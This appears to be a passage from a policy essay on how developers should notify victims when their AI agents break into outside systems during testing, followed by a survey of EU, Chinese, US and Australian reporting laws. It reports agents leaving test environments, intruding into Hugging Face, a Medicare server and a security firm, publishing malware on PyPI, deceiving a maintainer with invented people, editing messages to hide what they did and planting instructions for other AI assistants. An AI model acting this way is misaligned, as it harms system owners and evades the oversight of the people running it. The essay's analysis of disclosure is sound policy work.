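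These reviews are also a good reason to publish incidents quickly. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found break-ins at three organisations. It has told two of them but has not yet reached the third. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, the three might have waited much longer to find out.

It isn't always clear when a company "knows" about a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* dates the first of these signs to late May. That month, agents also used Hugging Face tokens that other people had accidentally exposed online. The break-in happened in July, so nobody could have warned Hugging Face about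 it in May, but a short message about the tokens would have let Hugging Face revoke them and look for further misuse. A rule that requires notice only of a confirmed break-in would not have required that message.

OpenAI handled one earlier discovery quickly. On 5 July its staff found that agents had taken over an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's software-storage product, and they reported the vulnerability to JFrog the next day. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, with a named vendor and a familiar procedure. OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling outsiders that its agent had been inside their systems.

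#### Compared with what companies ask of finders

Bug bounty rules normally require finders who come across other people's data to stop, report it at once and delete any copies. An outside researcher who read files on a company's server and waited 29 days to report it would probably lose the company's safe harbour protection. Companies do ask finders to wait before publishing, often for about 90 days, but that wait starts only once the owner has received the report. OpenAI can't use this custom to defend the Medicare delay, because Services Australia could not fix a flaw it had not heard about.

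Anthropic's rule for vulnerabilities that attackers are already using is a better comparison. Under that rule, it aims to publish after seven days. The rule fits because an agent that has broken in has used the vulnerability, whether or not anyone intended it to. Anthropic publicly disclosed its own three incidents six days after identifying them, so it roughly met the standard it sets for others. It could do this safely because it named neither the organisations nor the exact weaknesses.

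The first message need not contain the whole investigation, though OpenAI might answer that it needed time to establish what the agent had done. Its policy requires an engineer to review machine-found vulnerabilities before the company reports them, and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published its full technical report 36 days after its first announcement. Fortune (2026) describes AI executives' demands for more detail in the meantime, but Hugging Face at least knew by then what it was dealing with.

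### An incident in the vulnerability inbox

OpenAI's email to Services Australia shows what can go wrong when a company reports a break-in as if it were only a vulnerability. OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public and labelled it a "security vulnerability". It explained that a model had found a way to run commands on the server, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no sign that the model had accessed patient records. It also offered a briefing and evidence.

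The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday. The agency's security team saw it the following afternoon, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the vulnerability the next Tuesday. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency then reported the matter to the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

OpenAI used the agency's published address, as a finder is supposed to do. A day and a half in an inbox would be unremarkable for an ordinary vulnerability, but somebody had already been inside the server, and that news should have gone to the agency's security operations centre, which was staffed day and night. Staff had to find out whether the agent had left anything behind and preserve logs that might soon expire. It would have been reasonable to expect a large company to telephone, especially after it had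 waited a month.

Governments and companies could make this easier by adding a separate contact for break-ins to their security pages, with a number that somebody answers at night. The developer should state in the subject line of its notice that unauthorised access has taken place. Its first message should include the dates, the systems, the addresses the agent came from and the name of a person who can answer questions. A follow-up can explain the vulnerability and suggest a repair.

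The tabled messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The affected party has a fair claim to a few days' warning before publication, since it must answer questions from the people who rely on it. But it shouldn't be able to veto publication, because other organisations may need the news to check their own systems. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised on the company's behalf before a parliamentary committee in October.

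### Who speaks for a registry's users?

A registry can receive a notice on its own behalf, but the people who could be harmed are often its users. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that copied a few rows from a private dataset on Hugging Face into a public one. The private dataset's owner most needed to know, but OpenAI may not have known who that was. Hugging Face did know, so OpenAI could reasonably notify Hugging Face and rely on it to tell the owner.

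GitHub acted as a coordinator for AISI as well as a host. It confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules, and it worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached.

One weakness of this arrangement is that a registry that was itself breached may be reluctant to tell users what it did wrong. The Hugging Face attack began with faults in the way the site processed datasets, so a candid message to users would also describe the site's own mistakes. Hugging Face published those faults before it knew who the attacker was, but another registry might be less forthcoming. The organisation that ran the agent should therefore keep its own list of affected accounts and ask the registry to confirm that it has told their owners.

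The second weakness is that many users have no account. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious package on PyPI, and PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that scanner to reach more of the company's systems. Anthropic notified the PyPI team and supplied technical details, but people can download from PyPI anonymously, so the team could not email everyone who had downloaded the package.

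Anthropic's post doesn't mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems, some of which were probably automatic scanners too. It also leaves out the package's name, although Anthropic promised a lightly redacted transcript of the run within a week. When HiddenLayer and Koi found malicious uploads, they published names or file fingerprints so that people could check their machines. A developer whose model made the malware can do the same on the first day, since the package is gone and its name is of no use to attackers.

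However, there has to be a limit on who is notified. In another of the three incidents, a model scanned about 9,000 addresses before it broke into one of them. Computers on the internet receive scans all day, so emailing the owners of all 9,000 addresses would mostly annoy them. It makes sense to notify everyone whose system the agent entered, whose credentials it used or whom it tried to deceive, and to report only the total number of others affected.

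### What a maintainer is owed

In AISI's case, a volunteer spent time on a fraudulent proposal and on arguments from invented people, although the open-source maintainer suffered no breach. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless, so the maintainer could not rely on the project's public page to work out what had happened.

AISI had the full record. It and GitHub notified the users the agents had contacted and cleaned up the fake material. An affected maintainer also needs a list of the false accounts, the original text of anything the agent altered, and a copy of the code, preferably before anyone deletes it. The maintainer can then look for other contributions from the same accounts and warn related projects. The agent had also left instructions intended for other people's AI assistants to follow, so a project should know which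 pages to check.

An apology takes little effort, and paying the maintainer for their time would be fair. The payments would be small compared with the cost of the tests. AI companies already pay people to sort through vulnerability reports, and a volunteer who has just blocked an attack by a company's model has helped that company more than most bounty hunters do.

Who gives the notice also matters. AISI catalogued 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI had set the task, opened the internet connection and kept the logs. Anthropic's breaches happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular, and Anthropic notified the victims. In practice, whoever holds the logs can write the most useful notice and should send it first. The model's developer should also be told, because the same model may behave the same way for another customer.

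### What the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies acknowledged they currently decide for themselves whether to notify. Several laws elsewhere set reporting deadlines, but they were mostly written for other kinds of events.

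| Law | First deadline | A registry | A volunteer project | A model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | 24 hours | No duty for hosting alone | No duty for unpaid individuals; lighter duties for organisations that act as stewards | A duty for software products it sells in the EU |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No duty | A duty only if it develops such a model | A duty for such models on the EU market |
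| China's vulnerability rules, since September 2021 | Two days | A duty for its own products | Unclear | A duty for its products in China |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty | No duty in practice | A duty above a computing threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No duty | No duty in practice | A duty for large developers |

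#### The Cyber Resilience Act and open-source stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the European Union. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send a national response team and the EU agency ENISA an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also send them a final report, within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

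These steps address the objection that a company needs time to investigate, because the first warning can be short and incomplete. But the Act covers only a manufacturer's own products. If an agent broke into a website through a vulnerability in JFrog's software, JFrog might have to report the vulnerability, while the agent's developer would have no duty to the website under the Act.

Even JFrog's duty might be disputed, because the Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told The Record that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lawyer could claim that an agent's unintended break-in falls outside the definition, although the damage may be the same. The separate duty to report severe incidents does not depend on a malicious actor, so it would cover some of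 these cases. The EU could remove the doubt with brief guidance.

The Act doesn't cover people who contribute to open-source software that they do not supply commercially, so most volunteers have no duties under it. A registry doesn't become a manufacturer merely by hosting other people's software in a public repository. The Act also creates a new category between the volunteer and the company, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. Software foundations are the obvious examples.

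From 11 December 2027 a steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the product, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that development. Authorities cannot fine a steward for failing to meet these duties. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI and supports the Python language, may well qualify as a steward. A steward has to be a legal person, so two friends who maintain a model-loading library don't qualify.

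From the same date, the Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to report it to whoever maintains the component, and to share the code for any fix it has written. In the invented Heron case, a cloud company that sold a product containing the loading library would have to report a vulnerability it found there to the library's maintainers, not just patch its own copy. An AI developer that only scans the library, or whose agent attacks it, has no such duty.

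#### The AI Act

The AI Act has two sets of rules on serious incidents. Under the first, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must normally report within 15 days, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The second already binds developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

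These duties apply to models on the European market. The Next Web points out that they may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI used it only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells a version of it, so the company might have to report only Sol's smaller part in the attack. All four incidents took place during testing, when developers switch safeguards off, and a rule that starts at release does not cover that period.

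#### China's two-day rule

China's rules require a vendor to report a vulnerability in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. If the fault lies in another supplier's component, the vendor must tell that supplier immediately. The duty applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw, so the ministry can hold details of many unrepaired flaws. Critics fear that state hackers could use them. The EU's 24-hour rule raises a milder form of the same worry because it also requires details before a repair, but only for flaws already being exploited or linked to severe incidents.

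Under the Chinese rules, finders also generally may not publish before the vendor has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. A researcher in China who found a jailbreak in four companies' models could probably write to all four, but might break the rules by sending the same report to CERT/CC. The text contains no exemption for open-source volunteers. Even under these rules, Chinese firms published more of their own vulnerabilities after Project Glasswing began, according to Mosk, who saw no sign that China had tightened disclosure.

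#### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it covers loss of control of a model or theft of its weights only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that neither met the definition, though the deception category leaves some room for dispute.

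New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter, but it would help little if the definition of an incident remained as demanding. In both states the report goes to officials, as it does under the AI Act and, for the most part, under China's rules. None of the laws in the table requires a developer whose agent has broken into a system to tell the system's owner. The owner has to hope that the developer volunteers the information or that an official passes it on.

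#### What Australia plans

Australia may be the first country to write a law with these cases in mind. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident and said that AI companies would have to report breaches. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It has not released the review's findings, so outsiders can't see how the review judged the agency's handling of OpenAI's email.

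The review also asks for options for a new offence of failing to prevent such harm. Existing law seems to fit these cases badly because computer-crime laws usually require intent. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted by Jose and Thomas, thinks policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised intrusion.

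A threat of prosecution could make companies slower to report, or less eager to search old logs. The government apparently intends to counter this by giving companies that report in time some protection from penalties. That protection should also depend on telling the affected party, because otherwise a company could satisfy the regulator without informing the system's owner.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

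If companies get legal protection for promptly reporting break-ins they caused, outside researchers deserve it at least as much. A company's safe harbour cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, but a few countries have put protection for researchers into law.

Belgium allows a researcher to look for vulnerabilities in an organisation's systems without its permission. The researcher must have no intent to defraud or harm, do only what is necessary to show that the vulnerability exists, and send a first notice to the owner and the national response team within 24 hours of the discovery. A full report is due within 72 hours, and the researcher may publish only with the response team's agreement. In December 2025, Portugal adopted a similar exemption, which excludes methods such as phishing and requires the researcher to report immediately.

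The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. A later administration can withdraw that policy, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but not outsiders who test the models.

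Even the Belgian law helps with only part of AI research. It protects the discovery of vulnerabilities in computer systems, so it would cover someone who found a way into a model registry. A researcher who sends a chatbot thousands of questions to measure bias may not find a vulnerability in that sense. The exemption from computer-crime law also doesn't stop the chatbot's provider from closing her account or suing her for breaching the terms of service, both of which are more likely than a criminal charge.
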